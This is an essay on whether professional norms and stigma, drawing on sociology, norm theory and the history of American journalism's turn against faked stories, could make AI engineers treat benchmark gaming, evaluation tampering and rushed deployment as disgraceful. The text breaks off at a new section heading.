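# Can professional identity among AI engineers make safety shortcuts a disgrace?

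## Safety shortcuts, professions and stigma

A safety shortcut is a step that someone skips, weakens or misreports to save time or look better, leaving other people at more risk than they know. Most skilled occupations offer chances to take one. A reporter can invent a quotation, and an auditor can certify stock that nobody counted. Both acts were once fairly common, but either can now end a career, sometimes without a court case. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have their own shortcuts, and it is an open question whether they could come to treat them as a disgrace too.

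The shortcuts that matter most arise at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test what the model can do and how it might cause harm. The lab reports the tests and the known risks in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Customers and regulators rely heavily on these reports because few of them can repeat the tests.

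### Three practices and their innocent neighbours

Benchmark gaming means raising a model's score on a standard test, or benchmark, without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a lab wants to rank high on a public benchmark of 500 programming problems. An engineer finds the problems and their solutions online, rewords them slightly and adds them to the model's training data. The model's score rises from 61 to 78 per cent, but it still solves only 61 per cent of new problems of the same difficulty. A customer who chose the model for its higher score therefore gets a less capable model than they expected.

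The same inflated score can arise by accident. Labs collect much of their training data from the web, so if users of a programming forum had posted the problems and answers, the model would have trained on them. Such a leak is a fault in the work, and the team ought to correct the score. It becomes gaming when someone discovers the leak and publishes the score anyway.

Evaluation tampering means changing what a safety test covers, how staff score it or which results they report, in a way that misleads readers. It is undisclosed when the lab does not tell readers about the change. For example, a model might wrongly comply with nine of 100 test requests for help with a cyberattack. A manager strikes out eight of the nine as "ambiguous", and the system card reports one failure in 92 requests. The failure rate has dropped from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent, although the model has not changed.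 A team might have honest reasons to strike out the same eight requests, since test questions are sometimes badly worded. If it publishes both figures and explains the deletion, it has disclosed the change of method, and readers can judge it for themselves.

Rushed deployment means releasing a model, or using it inside the company, before the planned safety work is complete. For example, a lab might schedule three weeks of testing, learn that a competitor is about to launch, and release after one week without finishing the tests. A lab that finishes the same tests in five days by using more machines has not rushed, even though it releases sooner. A weakness of this definition is that it depends on the lab's own plan, so a lab that plans almost no testing could release very early without counting as rushed.

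In each pair, an outsider may see much the same score, failure rate or release date. The cases differ in what the staff knew, what work they did and what they told others. Any attempt to make the shortcuts shameful has to account for this, because the people condemning them will often start from evidence that fits both cases.

### What stigma is

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), traced the word to the ancient Greeks, who cut or burnt signs into the body to show that the bearer was a slave, a criminal or a traitor. He used it for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". Some of these attributes were physical, and others came with race, nation or religion. Misconduct at work relates to a third kind, which he called blemishes of character, such as dishonesty, that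 other people infer from a known record.

Goffman distinguished the discredited, whose flaw others already know about, from the discreditable, whose flaw would disgrace them if it became known. An engineer who has secretly tampered with a test is discreditable. The engineer has not yet lost any standing, but hiding the tampering is evidence that a stigma exists.

Goffman also insisted that no attribute is discrediting in itself, because stigma depends on what people expect of someone in a given role. He observed that in some jobs people without a degree conceal the fact, while in others the few graduates conceal their education. He also distinguished supporting a standard from having to live up to it. For example, a businessman may demand ascetic behaviour from monks without supposing that he ought to practise it himself. Stigma arises only where everyone expects the members of a group to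 meet the standard themselves. Professional identity matters here because it is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to an occupation and meeting its standards. Many people think safety tests should be honest, but faking one threatens the self-image only of those who see honest testing as part of who they are, and whose colleagues see it that way too.

Goffman's account centres on how people see and treat one another face to face. *Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) breaks stigma into components and adds power, the one most relevant to an occupation. People pick out a difference and label it, connect the label to bad qualities, and separate "them" from "us". The labelled person then loses status and suffers discrimination. Link and Phelan call this stigma only when all of it happens together and those doing the labelling hold power over those they label.

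In one experiment they describe, researchers gave people short descriptions of a person. A random half of the descriptions called the person a former mental patient, and the rest said a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed that mental patients in general are dangerous tended to reject the person described as a former mental patient, but the same belief made no difference when the label was back pain. The mental patient label led respondents to apply what they already believed about the group to an individual. The label "data fabricator" works similarly in science, since a listener who hears it stops trusting the person's other results.

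Link and Phelan write that "it takes power to stigmatize". In their example, psychiatric patients privately call certain staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The patients go through every mental step of stigmatizing, but the staff suffer almost nothing because the patients control nothing that the staff need. One of the tests Link and Phelan propose is whether the people who disapprove control access to jobs. By that test, angry posts about a lab's inflated benchmark score do not amount to stigma if every employer in the field would still hire the person responsible.

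Link and Phelan wrote mainly about people who had done nothing wrong, such as those with a mental illness, and they wanted to reduce stigma. Using their account to ask how misconduct might become shameful reverses that purpose. They found stigma hard to remove because it works through many channels at once, and when one closes another takes its place. That persistence makes stigma useful against a cheat but terrible for someone whose colleagues have wrongly accused them.

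Stigma here means a lasting loss of standing that follows a person from job to job, beyond any formal penalty. It is much stronger than mild disapproval. Colleagues may grumble about a programmer who writes no documentation, but they will still recommend that programmer for the next job. Stigma is also separate from illegality. Many drivers who are fined for speeding talk about it openly, while a reporter who invents a harmless quotation may never work for a newspaper again, even though inventing one is usually not a crime.

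### What counts as a profession

If stigma depends on power over people's working lives, it matters which occupations hold that power over their own members. The usual answer is the professions, though scholars have never agreed on what a profession is. Khoury (1980), in *Sociology of the Professions*, compared 26 published definitions and found 14 attributes among them. The most common were skill based on theoretical knowledge and a required course of training. Twelve definitions mentioned service to the public and nine mentioned tests of competence.

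A profession, as the term is used here, has long training, control over who may enter, a code of conduct, and the power to expel members. A textbook list published by eCampusOntario includes the first two, with the professions themselves controlling admission to practice within the limits of the law. Many occupations have only some of the four features. A car mechanic may have years of training and a specialism, as a doctor does, but in most places no body of mechanics can strike a mechanic off a register.

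Lists of this kind have a poor reputation among sociologists. *Defining a Profession* (Saks, 2012) recounts critics' complaint that the scholars who drew up such lists had taken the professions' flattering descriptions of themselves at face value. Saks prefers a legal definition, under which an occupation is a profession when the state backs its right to keep a register and exclude outsiders. His best evidence is British medicine, which won that position in 1858, before doctors had much effective knowledge to protect. He also points to herbalists and acupuncturists in England, who had comparable expertise, although the government earmarked only the herbalists for statutory regulation.

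Saks's definition fits Link and Phelan's point about power, because a register is a list from which somebody can remove people. A code of conduct without that power may still guide those who already want to behave well, but it does not threaten anyone's livelihood. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the sociologist Harold Wilensky (1980) wrote that the main theme of his 1964 paper was that very few occupations will ever achieve the authority of the established professions. He added that serving clients tends to weaken colleagues' control over one another.

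An occupation that doesn't license its members can still penalise misconduct through other gatekeepers, meaning bodies that can refuse something people need. Academic journals, conferences, the organisers of a benchmark's public leaderboard or a handful of large employers can all be gatekeepers. They can make misconduct damaging to those responsible, provided that they care about the same things and learn who did what.

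### From tolerated to disgraceful

Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree. Dividing it into four steps makes it easier to track a practice over time, and each step has a sign that an outsider could in principle observe.

| Step | How colleagues regard the act | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated | An ordinary way to get the work done | People do it openly, and some boast of it |
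| Frowned on | Poor form | People hide it or make excuses, but those found out keep their jobs |
| Punished | A breach that carries a penalty | Someone loses a job or a bonus, and another employer then hires them |
| Disgraceful | Proof of what the person is like | Nobody in the field will hire them or put a name beside theirs |

The widest gap is between the last two steps, punishment and disgrace. A single employer can punish an engineer, but disgrace requires many employers and colleagues, most of whom the act never harmed, to reach the same verdict and stick to it. If a lab dismisses an engineer and a rival hires the same engineer the following week, the act has been punished but has not become a disgrace.

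These signs can mislead. People hide things to protect trade secrets as well as to avoid shame, and a field with no dismissals may be honest or may never catch anyone. A practice can also go through the steps out of order. A legislature can fine something that colleagues still tolerate, as with speeding. Practices can move back down the steps too. When people break a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, breaking it gradually comes to seem normal, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

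In *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?*, the sociologist Charles Bosk (2006) argued that people tolerate an arrangement as long as it seems natural and they cannot imagine an alternative. His example was the surgeon who bullies everyone in the operating theatre. Bosk wrote that if he had followed only one such surgeon, he might have mistaken the bullying for part of being excellent. But he had also watched the surgeon's colleagues get the same results while treating people with respect, which made the bullying look like a choice. This suggests that a shortcut is hard to condemn until somebody has shown that the work can succeed without it.

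### Which errors surgeons forgave

Bosk's earlier research bears on a different problem, which is how a group can condemn some failures harshly without frightening people into hiding all of them. According to the *Virginia Quarterly Review*'s "Morbidity and Mortality", he spent eighteen months as a University of Chicago graduate student in the early 1970s observing a surgical training programme to see how surgeons dealt with error. He wrote about it in his book *Forgive and Remember*.

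A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery lists Bosk's four kinds of error as technical, judgmental, normative and quasi-normative. In a technical error, the surgeon works conscientiously but their skill falls short. In a judgmental error, the surgeon chooses the wrong treatment. A normative error is a failure of duty, as when a trainee does not tell the senior surgeon that a patient has got worse. A quasi-normative error breaks a rule that only one senior surgeon insists on, such as doing a procedure a certain way.

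The surgeons Bosk studied responded to the kind of error rather than the amount of harm. According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of medical error in Britain's National Health Service, they forgave errors of technique and judgment so long as nobody repeated them, and even saw them as chances to teach. Senior surgeons fiercely reprimanded juniors for normative errors, including something as small as bad timekeeping, which they saw as moral failings that reflected on the person and that person's superiors. A surgeon could keep the group's trust even if a patient died after a technical error, while a trainee who turned up late could lose some of it even if no patient was harmed.

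This made sense because bodies vary and medical knowledge is limited, so every surgeon will sometimes fail, and a group that disgraced people for failing would soon have no members. But any surgeon can keep a colleague informed. Forgiveness also helps people learn from mistakes. Bosk later wrote that "naming, blaming, and shaming" individuals stops people from sharing the knowledge that would prevent the next mistake. A profession can therefore stigmatize some failures and forgive others. The same distinction separates each AI shortcut from the honest mistake it resembles. An engineer who finds leaked test questions in the training data and reports them has made, at worst, a technical error, while one who finds them and keeps quiet has failed in a duty. If colleagues treat both as cheats, the first engineer will learn to keep quiet too.

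The surgeons' judgments about what to condemn were far from perfect. In the quasi-normative category, they treated going against a superior's personal preferences as a moral failing, and the same could easily happen in a technical field full of strong opinions about method. Forgiving errors could also turn into concealing them. *The Moment of Patient Safety* reports that British doctors, too, tended to forgive and suppress routine errors unless they were serious or repeated, and it quotes a regional director of public health in the 1990s who said that doctors "overwhelmingly cover up". Patients had no say in whether doctors forgave one another for harming them.

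Rank also led the wrong people to fear disgrace. Bosk's 2006 article discusses an operation on a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, in which the guidewire for a catheter appeared to pass into the heart. An X-ray technician and the anaesthesiologist both noticed but said nothing, because the senior surgeon was known for berating people who offered unrequested advice on "his case". The boy later needed two emergency procedures to drain fluid from around his heart. The staff who could have warned the surgeon feared losing standing, while he had little to fear from anyone present for discouraging such warnings.

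## How condemnation spreads among colleagues

People seldom decide on their own that a common practice at work is shameful. They watch what their colleagues do and guess what those colleagues think of it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in "The Rules We Live By", treats these as separate beliefs and defines a social norm in terms of both.

In her account, a rule is a norm in a group when enough members know about it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some members will conform only if they also think someone might punish them for not doing so. People differ in how many others they count as "enough".

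The preference is conditional, which separates a norm from a private moral conviction. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would stay truthful if he discovered that everyone around him lies. He might well answer that doing so would be stupid. She also describes a society where bribery is illegal and many people sincerely condemn it, yet bribes are common and nobody does much about them.

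She makes the point more precise with a simple game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other player with nothing. Someone who cares only about the money will always defect, because defecting pays 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, but prefers mutual defection to cooperating alone. Two such people can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection and stay there. If the players are engineers at rival labs, the same engineer might finish a safety test one year and skip it another, depending on what they expect the rival to do.

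The two expectations can conflict. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They led dictators to believe that other dictators acted either fairly or selfishly, and that other dictators thought either fairness or selfishness was right. When the two beliefs conflicted, what dictators expected others to do predicted their choices. What they thought others approved of made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for that expectation. Dividing money in a laboratory differs greatly from signing off a safety test in front of colleagues, but the result suggests that a public statement against benchmark gaming would do little among engineers who believe that every lab does it.

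### Why anyone bothers to disapprove

Confronting a colleague is unpleasant and may end a friendship or jeopardize a promotion, so it is puzzling that people punish breaches of a norm at all. The legal scholar Richard McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, starts from the fact that people want others to think well of them. People can think less of someone without losing anything themselves. McAdams accepts that each loss of esteem is often tiny, but argues that it can still produce a powerful norm, because people try hard to avoid being the odd one out and sometimes compete to look heroic.

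*Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) lists three conditions for a norm to arise in this way. There must be a strong pattern of approval or disapproval of the act. People who do it must run some risk that others will find out. And the group must come close to common knowledge of both facts, meaning that members know them and know that other members know them.

AI engineers could easily meet the first condition and fail the other two. Suppose everyone at a lab despises padding the training data with benchmark questions, but only a team of four can see the data. An engineer on that team risks little by padding it. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that people can escape disapproval by misbehaving in secret, and can even win esteem by fooling others into thinking they have behaved well. Colleagues may congratulate the engineer on a score that would disgust them if they knew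 about the padding.

Low esteem becomes stigma only when people with power over jobs act on it. They need not be especially moral to do so. McAdams and Rasmusen describe an earlier model of Rasmusen's in which employers turn away people with criminal records simply because they expect them, on average, to be worse workers. A lab that depends on accurate tests would have a similar reason to turn away a tester who had faked results. But an employer learns very little from a record of faking if most of the other applicants have done the same without being caught. This kind of stigma is therefore likely to be weakest where faking is most common.

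### Breaking the group's rule as a cost in itself

Some people behave well when nobody could possibly find out. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2008), in *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, account for this by adding a term for identity to the usual description of what a worker wants:

U = ln y − e − t|e* − e|

Here U is the worker's overall satisfaction, y is income and e is effort. The ideal amount of effort for someone with the worker's identity is e*, and t measures how much it hurts to depart from it. Suppose pay is fixed and a worker is doing less than the ideal. One more unit of effort lowers satisfaction by 1 through toil and raises it by t through better self-image. If t is above 1, the worker will work up to the ideal without supervision. If t is below 1, the worker will do as little as possible.

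Akerlof and Kranton (2005) had earlier used the United States Military Academy at West Point as an example. The academy wants cadets to see themselves above all as army officers, so that they feel bad about themselves when they fall short of what an officer should be. Akerlof and Kranton consider this the ideal way to motivate people whose effort is hard to observe or reward. Much safety testing is like this, because a careless search for dangerous behaviour and a thorough one can both end in a report that nothing was found.

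A strong professional identity helps safety only if its ideal is careful work. The formula measures distance from the ideal in either direction, so doing more than the group expects also hurts. In a team that prides itself on shipping quickly, a tester who insists on a third week of tests feels like a bad colleague.

It is unclear how far an employer or a profession can change that ideal. McAdams and Rasmusen say the moral beliefs behind guilt are hard to shift after childhood, whereas West Point bases its training on the assumption that young adults can acquire a new identity. Both could be right if training works by teaching people to apply their existing beliefs to new acts. Most adults already think lying is wrong, so a new engineer might only have to learn to see deleting failed tests as lying.

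### A worked illustration

A single inequality can hold these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it greatly simplifies how people decide. A person takes the shortcut when

G > p(F + sE) + I

G is what the person gains from the shortcut, and p is the chance that others detect it. F is the formal penalty, such as a lost bonus. E is the standing the person would lose if every peer condemned them, and s is the share of peers who would. I is the harm to the person's self-image, which occurs whether or not anyone finds out. Let G be 10, F be 20, E be 100 and I be 1.

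| Chance of detection (p) | Share of peers who condemn (s) | Expected cost | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 11 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 13 | No |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.4 | Yes |

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the person no longer gains from the shortcut once more than 70 per cent of peers condemn it. Tripling the chance of detection deters the person even if only a fifth of peers condemn it. In the last row, every colleague would condemn the shortcut, but the person still gains a lot from it because colleagues can only condemn what they know about. With these numbers, even universal condemnation would not deter the person if the chance of detection were below 7.5 per cent.

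I is the only term without this problem, because p does not multiply it. To deter the person in the last row, the harm to self-image would have to rise from 1 to more than 7.6. But McAdams and Rasmusen note that more people will break a norm if the material benefit of breaking it rises and the guilt stays the same. If a competitor's launch doubled G to 20, the shortcut would be worth taking in all four rows.

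p and s are related, although the inequality treats them as unrelated. Colleagues who condemn a practice are more likely to report it, so a rise in s should raise p. A very large E may lower p, because the culprit has more reason to hide the act and a colleague may hesitate to report something that would end a career. People also act on what they believe s to be, which they mostly have to judge from what their colleagues are willing to say aloud.

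### One missing voice

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied situations where each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of a dull lecture as well.

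Take 100 engineers who have all learned that their company published an inflated safety score. One has a threshold of 0 and will object whatever the others do. Another has a threshold of 1 and will object once one colleague has, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first engineer objects, which prompts the engineer with a threshold of 1 to object. Those two objections prompt the engineer with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have objected.

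If an engineer with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, the first engineer still speaks, but nobody else is willing to be second and the protest ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An outsider would probably conclude that the first company had a culture of integrity and the second had one crank, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

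A newcomer to the second company hears one colleague in 100 object. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the inequality then gives a similar shortcut an expected penalty of 3.1. A newcomer to the first company hears everyone object, which raises the expected penalty to 13. The two newcomers would therefore learn opposite lessons, although their colleagues hold almost the same opinions.

A person's threshold depends partly on how much they risk by acting. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because striking with only a few others is more dangerous for them. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on the job would wait for more colleagues to object first than an engineer with savings and other job offers would. The spread of condemnation also depends on who hears the first objection. The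 engineer who would speak second may never hear it if they work in a different building, or at a different lab under a confidentiality agreement.

Cascades probably break less easily than the model predicts. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, objected that real people do not know their own thresholds exactly. In their simulations, a person becomes more likely to act as the number of others acting approaches the threshold, and has a 50 per cent chance of acting once it is reached. At one of the noise levels they used, an engineer with a threshold of 2 who has heard one colleague object has about a 45 per cent chance of joining in. Small gaps between thresholds then rarely stop a cascade, and most of the unpredictability disappears.

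The same randomness helps in a harder case that Macy and Evtushenko describe, where everyone in the group has a threshold of 1. They are all keen to act, but with exact thresholds they would wait forever for someone else to start. With a little randomness, somebody eventually goes first by accident.

### Hidden opinions

A group that waits in this way looks contented from outside. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. McAdams and Rasmusen summarise his argument as saying that this can lead to very sudden reversals of public opinion. Kuran's examples include the fall of the communist regimes, which came when most citizens discovered that others had also been feigning support.

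People can also misjudge one another's views without living under a dictatorship. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If 80 per cent of engineers privately condemned a shortcut but each believed that only 20 per cent did, they would act as if the shortcut's cost were 5 when it was really 11. Publishing the results of an anonymous survey might be enough to correct them.

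Publicity can also do harm, because hidden conduct may be worse than public opinion suggests. Bicchieri observes that when people can break a norm in private, many may endorse it publicly while ignoring it. She suspects that such norms last a long time because nobody sees the breaches, then decay quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. An exposé reporting that most labs game their benchmarks might therefore weaken the norm against doing so. Given the dictator experiment, it would be safer to publicise the labs that do not game them.

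Laboratory experiments confirm that groups can get stuck with norms they would be better off without. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) set up small societies whose members' preferences gradually moved away from the established norm. For 96 per cent of these societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When members could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and the harmful norm survived. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than the rest.

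In another laboratory study, *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) found that a lag between supporting a change and seeing it happen kept an unpopular norm in place. Talking to one another helped people choose better norms, but not reliably when they were very unsure whether any change would come. An engineer who objects to a rushed release is in a similar position, because any trouble with the boss starts at once, while a change in the industry's habits may take years.

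### How large a minority needs to be

If most people wait for others, a small group that refuses to wait might be able to move everyone else. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tried to measure how small that group can be. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired group members saw a picture of a person and typed a name for it. If the names matched, each player gained 10 cents; otherwise each lost 10 cents. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but did not know who the partner was or how many people were in the group.

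Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name and stuck to it. In five groups the confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the ordinary players switched in each of these groups. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, where there was just one more of them.

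Centola and colleagues suggest that a quarter of a group can win over the rest because players choose the name they have met most often in recent rounds, roughly the last 12. By chance, some players meet several confederates in a short time and switch to the new name. They then use it with others, who become more likely to switch too. If the confederates are below the critical size, these players drift back to the old name before there are enough of them to convert the others.

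Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent tipping point is not universal. None of their groups had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the experiment locates the tipping point only roughly. In their simulations, it rises to about 40 per cent if people remember their last 100 encounters, and falls below 10 per cent if people like the new option twice as much as the old one. Engineers with long careers may be closer to the long-memory case.

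A bigger difficulty is that players gave up nothing by changing the name they used for a face. Neither name was better, and a player who switched at the right moment earned more money. McAdams and Rasmusen would call the shared name a convention, like driving on the right, because self-interest alone holds it in place. A norm against safety shortcuts requires people to give something up, and someone who breaks it often gains most when everybody else keeps it. The players also saw their partner's choice after every round, so nobody could lie about which name they had typed, whereas a tampered test can stay hidden for years. The experiment is good evidence that a stubborn minority can overturn a habit of coordination, but weak evidence that a quarter of AI engineers could make their colleagues accept a rule that requires sacrifice.

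*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model for behaviour that requires some sacrifice. The same intervention can tip a population into the new behaviour, barely affect it or cause a backlash, depending on the size of the sacrifice and how much people care about fairness. The prospects are good when the sacrifice is small and many people feel uncomfortable about being better off than others, and bad when it is large and people mainly look after themselves or resent falling behind. People at a lab that delays a release while its rivals go ahead have good reason to resent falling behind.

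A determined minority can also make shortcuts acceptable. The confederates in the naming game succeeded because they never gave way, even though the new name was no better than the old one. If a quarter of a team always skipped the last round of tests and visibly got away with it, they might sway the rest as effectively as a quarter who always insisted on the tests. They would have an advantage the confederates lacked, since each colleague who joined them would also save time.

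## How journalism made invented stories a firing offence

American journalists have never needed a licence, so no official body can take one away. A reporter who invents a source can still expect to be fired and may never get a similar job again. But in the 1880s, reporters openly made up details, quotations or whole interviews to improve a story. They called this faking, and some recommended it in print.

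An 1887 article in the trade magazine *The Writer* called faking "an almost universal practice", according to American Heritage's *Faking It*. The article distinguished faking from ordinary lying by saying that reporters should not make up the important facts but could supply unimportant details from "a healthy imagination". *I believe in faking*, by the historian Andie Tucher (2017), quotes an 1887 contributor to the magazine who described this as "not exactly lying". His example was a professor who had disgraced himself over a "washed-out blonde" of 23. He thought readers would much rather hear about a charming brunette of sixteen.

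Shuman gave the same advice in his 1894 manual for beginners, *The Art and Practice of Journalism*. He stated the rule as "truth in essentials, imagination in non-essentials" and said every newspaper office considered it legitimate. His reasons were mostly practical. An evening paper often went to press before a wedding or lecture had finished, so the reporter described the scene as it would probably look. But Shuman also warned that anyone who faked a story to avoid the work of getting the facts was a fool and would soon be out of a job. He told of an editor who prepared a vivid description of a meteor shower and printed it after a night of solid cloud. The whole city laughed, and the editor lost his post.

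Pay and competition encouraged faking. Many reporters earned about five dollars for each column printed and nothing for work the editor left out. American Heritage recounts how William Salisbury, a Chicago reporter, covered a streetcar accident in 1900 that had slightly injured three people. He and the reporters from five other morning papers went to a tavern and agreed on a story with fifteen injured.

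Honest reporters could get into trouble with their editors. In 1913 Isaac White of the New York *World* asked a shipping reporter why half a dozen of his shipwreck stories had each included the rescue of a cat. Cassandra Tate described the exchange in an article excerpted in *Shipwrecked Cats* (2015), and *Pulitzer's Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play* (2013) gives the reporter's answer, quoting a book by Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel. He said that one wrecked ship had carried a cat, and editors scolded the reporters who failed to mention it. The next wreck had no cat, but those reporters added one to be safe. The man who had reported the real cat didn't add one, and this time he was scolded. After that, they all put a cat in their stories. This closely fits Bicchieri's account of norms, since each man invented a cat because he expected the others to.

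The mistake most likely to get a newspaperman dismissed in the 1890s was missing a story that rivals had. Shuman reports that the Chicago *Tribune* dismissed three men in 1893 for cutting the story of a bank failure to a couple of short paragraphs. But a good man who was dismissed rarely had trouble finding another job. One night editor was dismissed for printing an obituary of Harriet Beecher Stowe while she was still alive, and he was soon earning $7,500 a year in New York. On the four-step scale from tolerated to disgraceful, his mistake was punished but not disgraceful. Readers would also have struggled to hold a mistake against the person who made it, because by Shuman's estimate they knew fewer than one newspaper writer in a thousand by name.

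Faking was probably less accepted than its defenders claimed. Tucher finds that its critics always outnumbered its defenders, and people who want to excuse a practice have a reason to say that everyone does it.

### The turn around 1900

By the late 1890s, Tucher writes, reporters had found that boasting about faking no longer charmed anyone. Some kept inventing things but now denied it. Adolph Ochs bought the *New York Times* in 1896 and promoted it as the respectable alternative to the sensational papers of Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst. In *The History of Fake News, with Andie Tucher* (Carnegie Council, 2018), she also mentions the era's political reform movement, the prestige of scientific observation and anger at the overheated coverage of the Spanish-American War. A few months after the war, the managing editor of Pulitzer's *World* told his staff that the paper had made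 "great mistakes" and that they must "above all, be right".

The trade press began to report dismissals for faking. Rodgers (2007), in *The Problems of Journalism*, went through 22 years of the weekly *Editor & Publisher* page by page. In 1907 a Californian publisher proposed a commission to license journalists and so "keep liars out of the newspaper calling", but nothing came of it. In 1909 the managing editor of Hearst's *New York American* gave an interview about his paper's accuracy, and the headline mentioned that the paper had fired a man for writing a bogus interview. Hearst's papers were notorious for sensationalism, yet even this one wanted credit for the dismissal.

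In 1913 Ralph Pulitzer, Joseph's son, set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at the *World*. Its staff checked the paper for errors and asked readers to report any they found. Until then, a reader who spotted a fake had little reason to think anyone at the paper wanted to know. According to Journalism History's *Tucher Podcast* (2023), Pulitzer also authorised the firing of reporters who made mistakes too often. Other newspapers wrote to ask how the system worked.

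The *World*'s owners did not apply the rule consistently. In December 1912 Ralph Pulitzer had told the first students at Columbia University's journalism school that a paper that prints a deliberate fake is a "degenerate and perverted monstrosity". Three months later his own *Evening World*, which competed with Hearst for readers who wanted entertainment, ran a front-page story about a lizard whose victims died the next time the clock struck four. The bureau faded away around the First World War.

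Editors wrote journalism's first national code in response to criticism. In January 1922 *The Atlantic Monthly* published two articles criticising newspapers, one of which suggested that editors write a code of ethics. Casper Yost, a St Louis editor, was furious and wrote to a few dozen colleagues, according to the American Society of News Editors' published history. He founded the society as a result, and its members drafted their Canons of Journalism that autumn and adopted them at their first convention in April 1923. The canons called for truthfulness, accuracy and impartiality.

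Codes like this one stated the rule but left punishment to individual editors. The code that the Society of Professional Journalists adopted in 1973 included a pledge that members would "actively censure" violations. Casey Bukro, who presented the code to the members, recalls in Chicago Headline Club's *A Lifetime of Journalism Ethics* (2020) that the society's leaders responded with a cautious campaign to hang copies on walls.

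### Schudson's four conditions

In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, the sociologist Michael Schudson (2001) asked why an occupation turns a habit into a moral rule. Most people like ice cream, for example, but nobody regards disliking it as a failing. He studied objectivity, the rule that reporters should separate facts from values and report only the facts. He proposed four conditions that encourage people to put such rules into words. The first two in the table draw on Émile Durkheim's ideas about solidarity, and the other two on Max Weber's ideas about control.

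| Condition | Why it produces a stated rule | American journalism by the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies | Speakers have to say what the group stands for | Editors' conventions and speeches to new students |
| Contact or conflict with outsiders | Members define themselves against another group | Press agents, with nearly 1,000 publicity bureaus in Washington by 1920 |
| Teaching newcomers in large numbers | Teachers need rules they can say aloud | Journalism schools and textbooks |
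| Control of subordinates | Superiors want juniors to follow rules, though they may prefer discretion for themselves | Editors in charge of large reporting staffs |

Schudson cites evidence against a rival explanation, that the telegraph made reporting neutral. According to that explanation, reporters kept to the facts because sending words by wire was expensive, and the wire services had to satisfy papers of every political party. But in Donald Shaw's study of presidential campaign coverage in Wisconsin newspapers, bias increased slightly between 1852 and 1880, while the share of stories that came by wire rose from zero to 47 per cent. If the telegraph had made reporting neutral, bias should have fallen somewhat in those years. It dropped sharply only between 1880 and 1884, as the share rose to 89 per cent. Schudson suspects that 1884 was unusual because many prominent Republican papers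 deserted their party's candidate.

According to the economic explanation, publishers dropped partisanship to win readers from both parties. But daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, so publishers could make money with many styles, and the bestselling papers were strident. Schudson's more basic objection to both explanations is that they account for a change in behaviour but not why anyone came to condemn those who behaved otherwise.

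The example of foreign correspondents gives his point about control some support. Editors could hardly supervise them, and they had more freedom to give their own judgments. If expensive telegrams had created the norm, correspondents overseas should have been among the most strictly bound by it.

Schudson's argument applies less well to invention. He notes that partisan journalists usually reject lying too, and the turn against faking began about twenty years before objectivity became a formal ideal. Money also explains more in this case. Ochs and the *World*'s managers evidently thought that readers would pay for a paper they could trust, and one speaker told the trade in 1916 that "the lying paper is a losing one". But Shuman had judged from sales that the public preferred lively stories to strictly accurate ones, and the *Evening World*'s editors apparently agreed. Since there were commercial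 reasons both for and against invention, the pressures Schudson describes could have helped decide the outcome.

### Cooke, Glass and Blair

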